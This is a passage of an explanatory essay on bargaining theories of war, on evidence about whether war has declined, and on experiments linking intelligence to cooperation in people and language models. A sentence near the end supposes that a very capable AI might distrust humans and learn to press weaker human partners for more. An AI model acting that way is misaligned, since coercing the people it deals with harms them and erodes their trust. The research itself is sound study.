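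A would learn nothing by asking B about its costs. Whatever the truth was, B would say 10 to get the better offer. To be believed, B has to do something that a less determined state would not risk, such as mobilising troops or staking its leaders' reputation on standing firm. Those actions can themselves make war more likely.

Fearon finds this pattern in the weeks before the First World War. On 21 July 1914 Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect, because German leaders knew Russia had reason to exaggerate. Three days earlier, Germany's secretary of state had predicted "some blustering" from St Petersburg. Germany's chancellor hid how firmly he supported Austria, partly to avoid looking like the aggressor. As a result, Britain may not have seen the need for a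 stronger warning until late in the crisis.

Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, they disagreed about their relative strength. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while Japan's chief of staff put its chances at 50% if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew how much its own army had improved. But if Japan had told the Russians how it planned to beat them, it would have been less likely to win.

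Better reasoning would prevent some of these wars. Analysts with the same information may reach different estimates because war is complicated, and Fearon allows that this may matter more than secret capabilities. When a rival refuses to back down, a rational government should wonder whether the rival is stronger than it had thought. Fearon knew of no clear case in which leaders had reasoned this way. More intelligent leaders might do better, but they would still have secrets and reasons to bluff.

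### Preventive war

States can also fail to settle when neither has secrets. In a commitment problem, a deal that would leave both sides better off fails because one side cannot bind itself to keep it later. This can lead to preventive war, in which a state attacks now because it expects the other side to be stronger later.

Suppose A and B must divide a prize worth 100 in each of two rounds. The winner of a first-round war gets both prizes, while the winner of a second-round war gets only that round's prize. Fighting costs A 10. A has a 60% chance of winning a war in the first round, but B is growing stronger. B proposes the split in each round, and in the first round it cannot commit to what it will offer in the second.

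Fighting now is worth 0.6 × 200 − 10 = 110 to A. To prevent this, B can offer at most the whole first prize, 100. A's gain in the second round depends on how weak it has become. If its chance of winning has fallen to 10%, a war would be worth 0.1 × 100 − 10 = 0 to A, so B doesn't have to offer anything. If its chance has fallen only to 30%, a war would be worth 20, so B has to offer 20.

| | A's chance falls to 10% | A's chance falls to 30% |
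|---|---|---|
| **A fights now** | 110 | 110 |
| **Most A can get from peace, round 1** | 100 | 100 |
| **What B offers in round 2** | 0 | 20 |
| **Total from peace** | 100 | 120 |

A attacks in the first case, and peace is possible in the second. The dividing line is a later chance of 20%.

The war leaves both sides worse off. If B also loses 10 by fighting, it expects 0.4 × 200 − 10 = 70. If B could have guaranteed A 100 now and 20 later, A would have had 120 and B 80. But a stronger B would have no reason to hand over the 20, and A knows it. In Fearon's account, the declining state fights because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't fear an attack or think its rival is especially greedy.

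Looking ahead makes the outcome worse here, as it did in the traveler's dilemma. A government that considered only the first round would accept an offer of 100, because it could expect only 50 from fighting over that prize, but a government that also works out the second round correctly attacks.

A rising state can sometimes avoid war by giving up part of its new strength. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too, as an example. This works only when a state can transfer the source of its power, and a province is easier to transfer than a growing economy.

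### First strikes, strategic territory and indivisible stakes

An advantage from striking first creates another commitment problem. Suppose, with the same single prize of 100, that A has a 75% chance of winning if it attacks first but only 45% if B does. A will attack unless its share is at least 65, and B will attack unless A's share is at most 55. No division meets both conditions, even though there are divisions that both sides prefer to war.

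Fearon compares the two states to gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated play doesn't help them, because a dead gunslinger cannot retaliate. Fearon doubts that this problem alone has caused many wars, because the European powers of 1914 had lived at peace for years with the same weapons. He finds it more plausible that an advantage from striking first narrows the range of settlements both states would accept and makes bluffing more dangerous.

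Sometimes the thing in dispute would make whichever state holds it stronger. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. One of Finland's main reasons was that it expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the refusal led to the Winter War.

Fearon's third explanation is that some prizes cannot be divided, such as a throne that only one prince can occupy. He finds this less convincing, because states can usually pay each other, make concessions on something else or draw lots. A lottery that gave A a 60% chance of the whole prize would be worth 60 to A and 40 to B, which is 10 more than war would be worth to each. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, concludes that indivisible stakes are another commitment problem. Both sides would prefer an arrangement of this kind to war,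 but neither can bind itself to accept the result if it loses.

Powell also shows that large, rapid shifts in power drive preventive wars, first strikes and fights over strategic territory. He thinks scholars have relied too heavily on secrets and bluffing to explain war, and offers the 1930s as an example. Britain and France made larger and larger concessions while they were unsure what would satisfy Hitler. As Britain learned more about him, it became more confident that it would rather fight than give him what he wanted. If uncertainty had been the main obstacle, learning more should have made a settlement easier.

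The historian A. J. P. Taylor claimed that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. But Fearon thinks that in 1914, German leaders' fear of Russia's growing army made them more willing to risk war, though it did not cause the war by itself. They seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

None of this lets anyone predict particular wars with confidence. Governments always have secrets and lack an enforcer, yet they settle most disputes. Erik Gartzke argues in *War Is in the Error Term* that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why one dispute ends in war and another does not is like explaining why a coin came up heads.

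### Preventive war in the laboratory

*Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) tested the theory on students in Nanjing, who played a two-round game for small sums of money. In each round, the rising player made an offer, and the declining player accepted it or fought. Unlike in the example above, a second-round war was fought over both rounds' prizes.

Each prize was worth 10 tokens, and fighting cost each player 5. In the main version, the declining player had an 80% chance of winning in the first round and 30% in the second. Fighting immediately was worth 0.8 × 20 − 5 = 11 tokens, one more than the rising player could offer in that round. In a second version, the declining player's first-round chance was 70%, so fighting was worth only 9. A third version kept the 80% chance but bound the rising player to its announced second offer.

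| Version | Self-interested players should | Share of games with an early war |
|---|---|---|
| Main version | fight | 56.6% |
| Smaller shift in power | settle | 41.0% |
| Rising player can commit | settle | 44.3% |

The differences go in the direction the theory predicts, but they are much smaller than it predicts. Many declining players took a safe 10 tokens over a gamble worth 11. Others fought when they could have had a better deal, often after a low offer. The rising players behaved much as Fearon would expect, offering an average of only 0.47 tokens out of 10 in the second round of the main version. Letting players exchange messages reduced early wars, as did keeping the same pairs together. When Abbink and colleagues raised the cost of fighting from 5 tokens to 9, early wars almost disappeared, provided the first offer was large enough.

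Kai Quek's *Rationalist Experiments on War* (2015) also found that the commitment problem sharply increased conflict. When power was shifting, private information made no significant difference. Both studies support the idea that the structure of a dispute affects whether people fight, though experiments with students playing for tokens can show little about how often governments would fight.

### Pinker's argument from reasoning to peace

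American and Chinese troops fought each other in Korea from 1950 to 1953. The psychologist Steven Pinker counts this as the last war between two great powers. In a talk covered by the World Bank, he also said that no developed nations had fought each other since the Second World War. Great powers fought more often in earlier centuries. Abbink and colleagues cite a count by the political scientist Graham Allison, who found that 12 of 16 cases in which a rising power challenged a ruling one ended in war, although the count depends on which rivalries one includes.

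Pinker (2011), in *Taming the devil within us*, claims that the world is becoming more peaceful partly because people are getting smarter. He starts from the Flynn effect, the rise in average IQ scores found in countries around the world (described in Big Think's *Blogging Better Angels*). In his view, better abstract reasoning helps people step back from their own group's point of view, so they can see that cycles of revenge are futile and treat violence as a problem to solve rather than a contest to win.

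He calls this a "moral Flynn effect" and, in a passage quoted by Big Think, suggests that it led to the "long peace" among the great powers. But he was tentative. Reason's *Are We Becoming Morally Smarter?* quotes him as saying that "the idea is not crazy".

Pinker also reports that, since 1946, fewer people have died in battle in America's wars under presidents with higher IQs. This correlation deserves little weight because it covers only about a dozen presidents, whose IQs researchers had to estimate.

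His mechanism would work up to a point in Fearon's model. Leaders who reason better may make fewer mistakes about who would win a war. Leaders who care more about foreign lives will see war as worse, which widens the bargaining range, but this is a change in their values rather than in how well they reason. Neither change lets a rising state make a binding promise about how it will use its future power.

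Reasoning can also serve violence. According to an essay in The Conversation, people who use violence to achieve a goal have to work out how it will get them there. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller, cited in a Law & Liberty review, notes that people have often fought wars to spread their own vision of a more enlightened world.

### The dispute over whether war has declined

Pinker's explanation assumes that war has become less likely. Braumoeller, who wrote *Only the Dead* largely to criticize that view, thinks the data do not show it. Part of the disagreement is about measurement. Pinker uses deaths in war as a share of population, which lets him compare small ancient societies with large modern states. National Geographic reports that Braumoeller wanted to measure how willing states were to fight, after allowing for their opportunities to do so. The world has more than eight times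 as many people as in 1800, so a war today would score less than an eighth as high on Pinker's measure as a war that killed the same number then, even if states were just as willing to start it.

Braumoeller used the Correlates of War data, a standard record of states' uses of force up to and including war. Marginal Revolution's *Frequency of conflict initiation worldwide* (2019) quotes his main finding that, apart from jumps during the world wars, the median rate at which states started conflicts quadrupled between 1815 and the end of the Cold War, then abruptly fell by more than half. He found no comparable change in how deadly wars were. According to the Mershon Center, a research institute at Ohio State University, he concluded that any apparent decline is within the normal range of variation.

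His earlier calculation about the largest wars is easy to reproduce. The Mershon Center's *An End to War?* gives his estimate that the past five centuries averaged two systemic wars (wars on the scale of the two world wars) per century, or a 2% chance each year. If the years are independent, the chance of going 70 years without one is 0.98⁷⁰, or about 24%, so a gap that long is unremarkable. The chance falls below 5%, the usual threshold for statistical significance, after about 150 years, which is how long Braumoeller said the world would have to wait.

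Aaron Clauset reached a similar conclusion in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), which compares wars between states from 1823 to 2003 with a simple model by Lewis Fry Richardson. In the model, the rate at which wars begin and the distribution of their sizes stay constant. It fits the record well, even though population, technology, trade and the number of states changed greatly. Clauset infers that efforts to prevent large wars since 1945 have not yet changed the statistics enough to tell whether they are working. He also warns that opposing trends could be cancelling each other out and hiding a real change.

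*On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015), by Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb, uses a much longer record. Mark Weisenborn, an army captain, first compiled the data and checked each conflict across sources. The record covers roughly the last two thousand years, and the analysis concentrates on conflicts that killed more than 50,000 people (Taleb, *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, 2020). After adjusting for unreliable casualty figures, Cirillo and Taleb found that a long quiet spell between these wars made the next one neither more nor less likely.

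Their other argument is that war deaths have an extremely fat-tailed distribution, as Cirillo explains in a section of *Forecasting* (2020). By many estimates, wars ten times as deadly are more than a tenth as common. A few enormous wars therefore account for most of the deaths, and an average taken over a quiet period will usually be far too low. Cirillo concludes that a few decades of relative peace are statistically meaningless.

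That is too strong, at least for systemic wars. Suppose the yearly chance of one is either still 2% or has fallen to 0.5%. By 2026 the world had gone 81 years without one, which had about a 19% chance of happening at the higher rate and 67% at the lower. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely should now think there is about a 77% chance that the lower one is right. The long peace is modest evidence that the risk has fallen, but luck could also explain it.

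### Intelligence, nuclear weapons, trade and institutions

If the risk has fallen, the explanation may not involve intelligence. Nuclear weapons, for example, make war between the powers that have them far more destructive. In the two-round example, A attacked because fighting was worth 110 and peace only 100. If the damage to A from fighting had been 60 instead of 10, fighting would have been worth 60, and A would have accepted the 100 however weak it expected to become. Any damage above 20 would have been enough to prevent the attack, even with the players no more intelligent and B still unable to bind itself.

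Trade can have a similar but weaker effect, because war interrupts it. International institutions might help by monitoring agreements and increasing the penalties for breaking them. Pinker himself credits trade, democracy and international institutions with discouraging war, so even in his account better reasoning is only one of several causes.

Researchers cannot separate these causes using the record of great-power war. IQ scores, nuclear arsenals, trade and international institutions all grew in the decades after 1945, and great powers have not fought each other since 1953. With no wars to study, researchers cannot check whether war was more common where one of these factors was missing. Nor can they compare the real Cold War with one in which the leaders were equally intelligent but had no nuclear weapons.

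The timing of smaller conflicts is slightly more informative. If rising intelligence were the main influence on how often states start conflicts, the rate should have fallen gradually as IQ scores rose. On Braumoeller's figures, it rose until the end of the Cold War and then dropped suddenly. *Trends in International Warfare*, a summary of his research project, links this rate to patterns of international order. A sudden change in that order fits the drop better than a slow improvement in reasoning does. But most of these conflicts were not between great powers, so better reasoning could still have helped to keep the peace between the United States and the Soviet Union.

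## Experiments on intelligence and cooperation in people

Experimenters can test people's intelligence, have them play a prisoner's dilemma and see whether the more intelligent players cooperate more. Historians can't make the same comparison for the Cold War, because they can't rerun it with more intelligent leaders.

### Comparing universities

The first broad evidence came from *Are smarter groups more cooperative?* (Jones 2008), which collected 36 repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments run at universities between 1959 and 2003. As a rough measure of the players' intelligence, Jones used their university's average score on the SAT, an American admissions test, rather than their own scores. Students cooperated 5% to 8% more often for every additional 100 points in their university's average. Axelrod had advised players who want cooperation to be patient and perceptive, and Jones thought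 more intelligent groups were following this advice without being told.

The weakness is that he compared whole student bodies. Universities with higher SAT scores may also have richer students, or students who are more likely to know one another, and the volunteers for an experiment may not resemble the average student. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2014) called his evidence "very indirect" for this reason in *Higher Intelligence Groups Have Higher Cooperation Rates in the Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, though they thought it broadly agreed with their own.

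Al-Ubaydli, Jones and Weel later ran a more direct test, reported in *Average Player Traits as Predictors of Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). They measured the intelligence of the players themselves and had them play ten rounds. Pairs with a higher average score cooperated more and also earned more, though the link with earnings was weaker. If the players knew the number of rounds in advance, the more intelligent pairs were not reasoning back from the last round to conclude that they should always defect.

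### Sorting players by intelligence

The most detailed evidence comes from *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2016), which appeared in a journal in 2019. The researchers gave students at the University of Warwick a Raven test, a nonverbal reasoning test in which people choose the missing image that completes a patterned grid. Two days later, those who scored above the median played in one session and the rest played in another.

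Nobody told the students how they had been grouped. When the researchers asked about 100 of them afterwards, only one or two guessed that the grouping had to do with intelligence.

Each student played a series of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, with a new anonymous partner for each. In each round, players got 48 units each if both cooperated and 25 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 50 and the other got 12. Defecting against a cooperative partner therefore gained a player 2 units immediately, but could lose them 23 in every later round. In the main version, each round had a 75% chance of being followed by another.

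For roughly the first 20 rounds, cooperation did not differ significantly between the higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups. It then rose to between 80% and 90% in the higher-scoring groups but stayed at about 40% in the lower-scoring ones.

Lower-scoring students were slightly more likely than higher-scoring ones to defect just after both players had cooperated. The researchers count this as an error because it earns less in the long run. Each such defection invited retaliation and made the other player warier of the next partner, so the small difference grew into a large one over a session. The higher-scoring students did not seem to be kinder. In a questionnaire, the two groups were about equally likely to say that they cooperated because it was right or because it made them feel nice.

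Proto and colleagues compare these errors to goal neglect, in which people know a rule and can state it but fail to apply it. A student may understand that cooperating earns more over the whole game and still take the extra 2 units.

They tested this explanation with games without this temptation. In the stag hunt, two players get 48 each if both choose "stag", but a player who chooses "hare" gets 25 whatever the other does, so nobody gains by abandoning a partner who chooses stag. Both groups soon settled on stag and stayed there, with no significant difference between them. Intelligence therefore seems to have mattered most where players had to weigh a gain now against a larger loss later.

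Personality had less lasting effects than intelligence. The researchers also sorted some students by agreeableness, a trait that includes trust and altruism. The more agreeable groups initially cooperated about 10 percentage points more often, but most of that gap closed as the less agreeable groups learned to cooperate. Groups that scored high on conscientiousness cooperated less, apparently because cautious people didn't want to risk being cheated.

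### Why the difference vanished in shorter games

The researchers ran the same game with a continuation probability of 0.5. Cooperation was low in both groups, and the difference between them disappeared in all but one session. They concluded that more intelligent players do not cooperate unconditionally.

The cooperation threshold from game theory does not explain this by itself. With these payoffs, the threshold is (50 − 48)/(50 − 25) = 0.08, so cooperation was an equilibrium in both versions. But cooperation was only worth trying if enough other people were also trying it.

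A player who cooperates until the partner defects earns more on average than one who always defects only if enough of the other players are also conditional cooperators. At a continuation probability of 0.5, a conditional cooperator can expect a total of 96 units against another conditional cooperator, while a defector can expect 75. Against a defector, the totals are 37 and 50, respectively. Conditional cooperation thus gains 21 units in the first case and loses 13 in the second, so the share of conditional cooperators must exceed 13/34, or about 38%. At a continuation probability of 0.75, the gain rises to 67 while the loss stays at 13, so a share of about 16% is enough.

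Proto and colleagues estimated which strategies the students were using by the last five games and what each would have earned against the other players in the group.

| | Higher-scoring, 0.75 | Lower-scoring, 0.75 | Higher-scoring, 0.5 | Lower-scoring, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Share who always defected** | 4% | 44% | 60% | 77% |
| **Units per round from always defecting** | 32.7 | 29.0 | 30.0 | 27.9 |
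| **Units per round from conditional cooperation** | 46.9 | 36.4 | 30.2 | 25.2 |

In the longer games, the 44% of lower-scoring players who always defected lost money by doing so. In the shorter games, about 40% of the higher-scoring players cooperated conditionally, which is almost exactly the tipping point. Higher-scoring players therefore earned about as much by defecting as by cooperating, and had little reason to prefer either.

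In one of the four higher-scoring sessions with short games, cooperation rose over time, while in the other three it fell or stayed roughly flat. The exception fits this explanation, because when a group starts near a tipping point, a few early partners can determine whether cooperation rises or falls. But the researchers left that session out when they said the groups were similar, so the claim that the difference vanished in short games is less secure than the finding from the longer games.

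Higher-scoring students also played faster, so they played more games. After equal experience, the gap between the groups in the longer games was still large, with 21% of higher-scoring players always defecting, compared with 43% of lower-scoring players.

### Mixed groups

Outside a laboratory, people of different abilities have to deal with each other. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2022), in *Intelligence, Errors, and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, studied such interactions with 214 participants in Heidelberg, using the same payoffs and a continuation probability of 0.75. About half played in groups sorted by intelligence and the rest in mixed groups. As before, the players did not know how the researchers formed the groups.

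The sorted groups showed the earlier pattern again, except that cooperation also rose in the lower-scoring groups, though more slowly and without becoming universal. Mixed groups cooperated at rates between the two, closer to those of the higher-scoring groups. Over the first 20 games, players in the lower-scoring groups earned 5.6 units a round less than players in the mixed groups, and players in the higher-scoring groups earned 2.5 more. Mixing therefore raised the earnings of lower-scoring players, reduced those of higher-scoring players, and raised the average. In later games, the higher-scoring players' loss was no longer statistically significant, while the lower-scoring players' gain remained.

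The lower-scoring players seem to have learned from the higher-scoring ones, who applied their strategies more consistently. In the sorted groups, the researchers estimated that lower-scoring players chose the wrong move about 7% of the time, against 3% for higher-scoring players. The lower-scoring players also more often lost track of what their strategy required after seeing their partner's move (2.7% against 1.5%). In mixed groups, their rate of wrong moves fell to about 4%.

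Errors matter because players have to keep cooperating in every round. In a four-round game, the average length here, two players make eight moves in total. If each move has a 4% chance of going wrong, they have about a 72% chance of finishing without a mistake. At 10%, the chance is about 43%. Errors thus reduce the value of cooperation and make always defecting, which is very simple to carry out, relatively more attractive. In Proto and colleagues' model, when the error rate is higher, more populations end up defecting, and grim trigger becomes more common relative to the more forgiving tit-for-tat.

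The more able players behaved as the model predicts. After a partner defected, they were less likely to cooperate in mixed groups than in groups of similar ability. In other experiments, though, the experimenters changed some players' moves at random, and players who knew this became more forgiving. Proto and colleagues suggest that people see no point in punishing a partner for a mistake the partner could not have avoided.

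### Telling players who is more intelligent

*Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, 2023) tested how people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma when they know how their ability differs from their partner's. Some players received their own and their partner's approximate intelligence scores, and others did not. The game used payoffs and a continuation probability that had previously produced high cooperation.

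Cooperation fell when players had this information. Higher-scoring players trusted lower-scoring partners less and cooperated less with them, and those partners more often cooperated and were cheated.

This caution was costly. With these payoffs, conditional cooperation beats constant defection when the chance that the partner is also a conditional cooperator is above about 16%. A more able player who defected for fear of being cheated must have thought the partner very unlikely to be one, expected the partner to make mistakes later, or not worked out the odds. Evidence from mixed groups suggests that this pessimism was often unjustified, because less able players learned to cooperate well when more able players gave them the chance.

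Lambrecht and colleagues also used the battle of the sexes, a game in which both players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. In one version, the player who got their preferred outcome received 48 and the other received 25, while both got nothing if they failed to coordinate. Players can share the gains fairly by taking turns. When the researchers disclosed the players' intelligence test scores, the more able players tried to force their preferred outcome instead, and coordination suffered. In another version, the less favoured player received only 12, and disclosure caused no significant disruption. The researchers suspect that the less able players were less willing to give in for so little, and that the more able players therefore stopped pushing.

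These results are relevant to other unequal agents too. An agent that plans well may still refuse a good arrangement because it expects its partner to plan badly and mishandle it. A very capable AI could view humans this way. It could also learn that a weaker partner gives in under pressure, and then demand more.

The comparison is limited, though, because disclosure changed the players' beliefs but not their power, and the abler player still needed the partner's cooperation to keep earning 48 per round. The type of information also matters. In two early sessions, Proto and colleagues told players their own scores and the session average, and cooperation did not seem to change. An AI system might judge a human partner from a long record of behaviour, whereas these players had little more than a rough comparison of test scores. Better information could correct the mistrust, or confirm it if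 humans were unreliable.

### One-shot games

About half of people cooperate with a stranger even when they play the prisoner's dilemma only once. If intelligence mainly helps people follow their incentives, more intelligent players should defect more often in this game.

The laboratory study *Intelligent people defect more in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma game* found the result stated in its title. It suggests that human brains evolved among people who would meet again, and that more intelligent players better understand that a one-shot game is different. This is a single study, and a related experiment suggests the opposite. Proto and colleagues describe a one-shot trust game in which the first player can send money to a second player, who decides how much to send back. Players with higher IQs sent more when they moved first. When they moved second, they returned more to partners who had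 sent a lot and less to those who had sent little, although a purely selfish player would have returned nothing.

The first movers may have trusted because they expected to gain from it. The second movers' choices are harder to explain by self-interest, because the game ended once they had chosen. It looks more as if they consistently applied a rule of fairness.

### Quick and slow decisions

Researchers also debate whether thinking harder makes the same person more selfish. In *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed*, Rand, Greene and Nowak (2012) gave each member of a four-person group some money and let them contribute any part of it to a common pot. The experimenters doubled the pot and split it equally among the four, so each unit contributed created two for the group but returned only half a unit to the contributor. People who decided quickly gave more, as did people told to decide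 within ten seconds.

Rand and his colleagues argued that cooperation usually benefits people in daily life, so they develop a habit of cooperating and follow it in laboratory experiments too. Given time to think, some realize that no one in the experiment will repay their generosity. On this view, deliberation reduces cooperation only where cooperation does not benefit the individual.

The finding about time pressure did not replicate well. In a 2017 *Registered Replication Report* by Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues, 21 laboratories repeated one of the experiments. Across all participants, people under time pressure contributed 0.4 percentage points less than people who had to wait, practically no difference. Among only those who obeyed the time limits, the hurried group contributed about 10 percentage points more.

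But about two thirds of the people under time pressure had missed the deadline, and fewer than a tenth of the other group had answered too soon. Excluding these people undoes the random assignment. If people who read and decide quickly also tend to be more generous, the hurried group will look more generous even if time pressure didn't affect anyone's choice.

Reviews that pooled many experiments have disagreed about whether relying on intuition makes people more cooperative. Rand's *Cooperation, Fast and Slow* (2016) combined 67 studies and found 17% more cooperation when experimenters encouraged intuition in games where cooperating could not benefit the player, but no significant difference in games where it could. *The intuitive cooperation hypothesis revisited* (Kvarven and colleagues, 2020) combined 82 experiments and found a much smaller effect, which was undetectable without six experiments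 that had asked people to rely on emotion rather than reason. Telling people to follow their feelings may also hint at the answer the experimenter wants, so it is doubtful that thinking by itself makes people less generous.

How quickly people choose also doesn't reliably show why they chose as they did. In the longer repeated games at Warwick, higher-scoring players took less time to cooperate than to defect, while lower-scoring players showed little difference. Cooperation had become a habit for the higher-scoring players, but only after they learned from experience that it earned them more. A similar question arises for AI, because some experiments have found that reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through intermediate steps before answering, cooperate less.

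### How far these results extend

In these experiments, more intelligent people cooperated more in repeated games that rewarded cooperation well, and the difference shrank or disappeared in games that did not. The main result appeared in studies in two countries, but the same research team ran both. Because researchers can't assign intelligence at random, some unmeasured trait that goes with high test scores could explain part of the result.

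All this evidence covers a narrow range of ability. In Heidelberg, the lower-scoring players had IQs between 76 and 106 and the higher-scoring players between 102 and 127. A trend across that range is weak evidence about minds far outside it. And if abler players cooperate more because they make fewer mistakes, further gains in ability would add little cooperation once mistakes are rare.

The players also had a lot in common. Most were students at the same university and had grown up among people who return favours and resent cheats. They could expect a partner to recognise an attempt to cooperate and to understand retaliation as a response to defection. Agents without those shared expectations might reason just as well and still fail to settle on cooperation.

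The stakes were small. Participants in Heidelberg earned about 23 euros in total, and each unit was worth 0.4 cents, so the immediate gain from cheating a cooperative partner was less than a cent. The payoffs also favored cooperation, because that small gain put a much larger stream of earnings at risk. People might reason differently if the gain were large enough to change their lives, let alone to decide which state dominates a region.

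Finally, no player could overpower another. A more intelligent player could defect, but could not take the partner's earnings, prevent retaliation or change the payoffs. If cooperation broke down, players of every ability earned 25 units a round, so the most intelligent had as much to lose as anyone else.

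## Experiments with language models

Telling people to decide slowly has had no clear effect on how much they cooperate, partly because many ignore the instruction. Researchers have more control over a language model, since they can make it write out a set number of reasoning steps before it answers, or compare an ordinary model with a reasoning model from the same developer. In two papers from 2025, more reasoning usually went with less cooperation. Tests on newer models suggest that the instructions and the rules of the game matter more than the amount of reasoning.

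### Reasoning in single-round games

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) first tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that normally answers without a separate reasoning stage, on one round of the public goods game. This is the four-player game with a common pot that Rand and his colleagues had used with people. The model could contribute all of its 100 points or keep them all, as a purely self-interested player would.

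GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials. When it had to write out five or six reasoning steps first, its contribution rate fell by about 60%, and with 15 steps the rate was 33%. Asking GPT-4o to reflect on its first answer and respond again had a similar effect.

The extra steps may have added a goal as well as more reasoning. GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one example the last step was to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest", though nobody had told it to be self-interested.

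Li and Shirado then compared ordinary and reasoning models from four developers. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player could keep 100 points or give them to its partner, who would receive 200. These payoffs are 100 times those used earlier. The table shows how many times each model cooperated in 100 trials.

| Ordinary model / reasoning model | Prisoner's dilemma, ordinary | Prisoner's dilemma, reasoning | Public goods, ordinary | Public goods, reasoning |
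|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o / o1** | 95 | 16 | 96 | 20 |
| **Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking** | 96 | 3 | 100 | 2 |
| **DeepSeek-V3 / R1** | 3 | 0 | 23 | 0 |
| **Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without / with extended thinking** | 100 | 96 | 99 | 93 |

Cooperation fell in every row, but by very different amounts. The Claude row best isolates the effect of reasoning, because it compares one model with its reasoning feature off and on. Claude's behaviour barely changed. The other rows compare separate models, which may differ in their training as well as in how much they reason. DeepSeek-V3 hardly ever cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, even without a reasoning stage.

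At these rates, two copies of GPT-4o would average 195 points each, and two copies of o1 would average 116. If GPT-4o played o1, GPT-4o would average 37 and o1 would average 274. So o1 would earn more than GPT-4o against either partner, but two copies of o1 would earn much less than two copies of GPT-4o.

However, the reasoning models were not purely selfish. In the dictator game, a player decides how many of its 100 points to give to a partner who has none and can do nothing in return. A player maximizing its own points would give nothing, but the reasoning models gave 28 to 42 points on average, compared with 41 to 50 for the ordinary models.

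o1 was not more aggressive than GPT-4o either. When Li and Shirado let models spend points to punish a player who had taken points from somebody else, GPT-4o did so in 98 of 100 trials and o1 in 59. In other developers' models, reasoning sometimes increased punishment and sometimes reduced it.

### Repeated games with rewards and punishments

Li and Shirado also had groups of four play the public goods game for ten rounds, with different mixtures of GPT-4o and o1. All-GPT-4o groups earned an average of 3,932 points, and all-o1 groups earned 740. When two of each played together, about 58% of their first choices were cooperative, but the rate later settled below 50%. GPT-4o cooperated less as the game went on, while o1 cooperated somewhat more. Within mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o, but groups with more o1s earned less.

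These rounds are a poor test of foresight, because Li and Shirado did not tell the models that the game would be repeated and described future interaction only as "uncertain". A player can't weigh future losses against a present gain if it doesn't know how likely another round is.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a richer game that economists had already tested with people. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every copy joined one of two groups and decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute to that group's pot. The game multiplied each pot by 1.6 and split it equally among the group's members.

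In one of the groups, members could then spend tokens to reward or punish each other. Spending one token either gave another member one token or took three away from them. Each member would earn 52 tokens a round if everybody contributed everything, and 40 if nobody contributed or punished.

| Model | Average contribution, out of 20 | Decisions to contribute 5 or less | Average earnings per round |
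|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary models** | | | |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| **Reasoning models** | | | |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |

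The people in the original experiment contributed 18.3 tokens on average, about as much as Llama. They enforced cooperation more often by punishing than by rewarding, while all the models did the opposite.

Every ordinary model contributed more than every reasoning model. But o3-mini contributed more when it reasoned more, the opposite of what the paper's title suggests. This trend is uncertain, because the high-effort version and o1-preview each played only once, while the other models played five times. Contributing more also doesn't guarantee a better result. High-effort o3-mini earned less than 40 tokens a round, which can happen only if the players destroy tokens by punishing one another.

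Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues asked each model to explain its decisions. In one explanation, from a group without punishments, o1-mini said that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff". That is correct for a single round. The experimenters also reshuffled the players' labels after every round, so nobody could recognise a free-rider and retaliate later. But the rest of the group could still have responded to free-riding by contributing less, which gave a far-sighted player some reason to contribute.

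The researchers also tested whether o1-mini's behaviour depended on details of the game. When they rewrote the instructions as a story about a community project, the share of decisions to contribute five tokens or less fell from 69% to 46%. When they raised the multiplier from 1.6 to 2.5, which reduces the loss from each token contributed, o1-mini contributed even less, 1.4 tokens on average. They ran each variation only once, and they conclude that the model's basic tendency to free-ride persisted. But a drop of 23 percentage points from a change of wording is too large to ignore, and a player responding sensibly to incentives should not contribute less when the loss from contributing is smaller.

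### Changing the rules

Both papers mostly tested models released in 2024. CoopEval, by Tewolde and colleagues, tests mostly newer ones and examines what happens when the rules reward cooperation. It includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-30B, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, and the older GPT-4o. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points and replaced the names of the games and moves with neutral labels.

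The models played four social dilemmas: the prisoner's dilemma and the small traveler's dilemma described earlier, a three-player public goods game, and a trust game. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more with a partner, and the partner decides whether to share the returns. Every combination of models played each game three times, both in its original form and with repetition, a mediator or a contract added. When reputation was added, partners changed from round to round. Each model made 8,586 decisions, for a total of more than 50,000.

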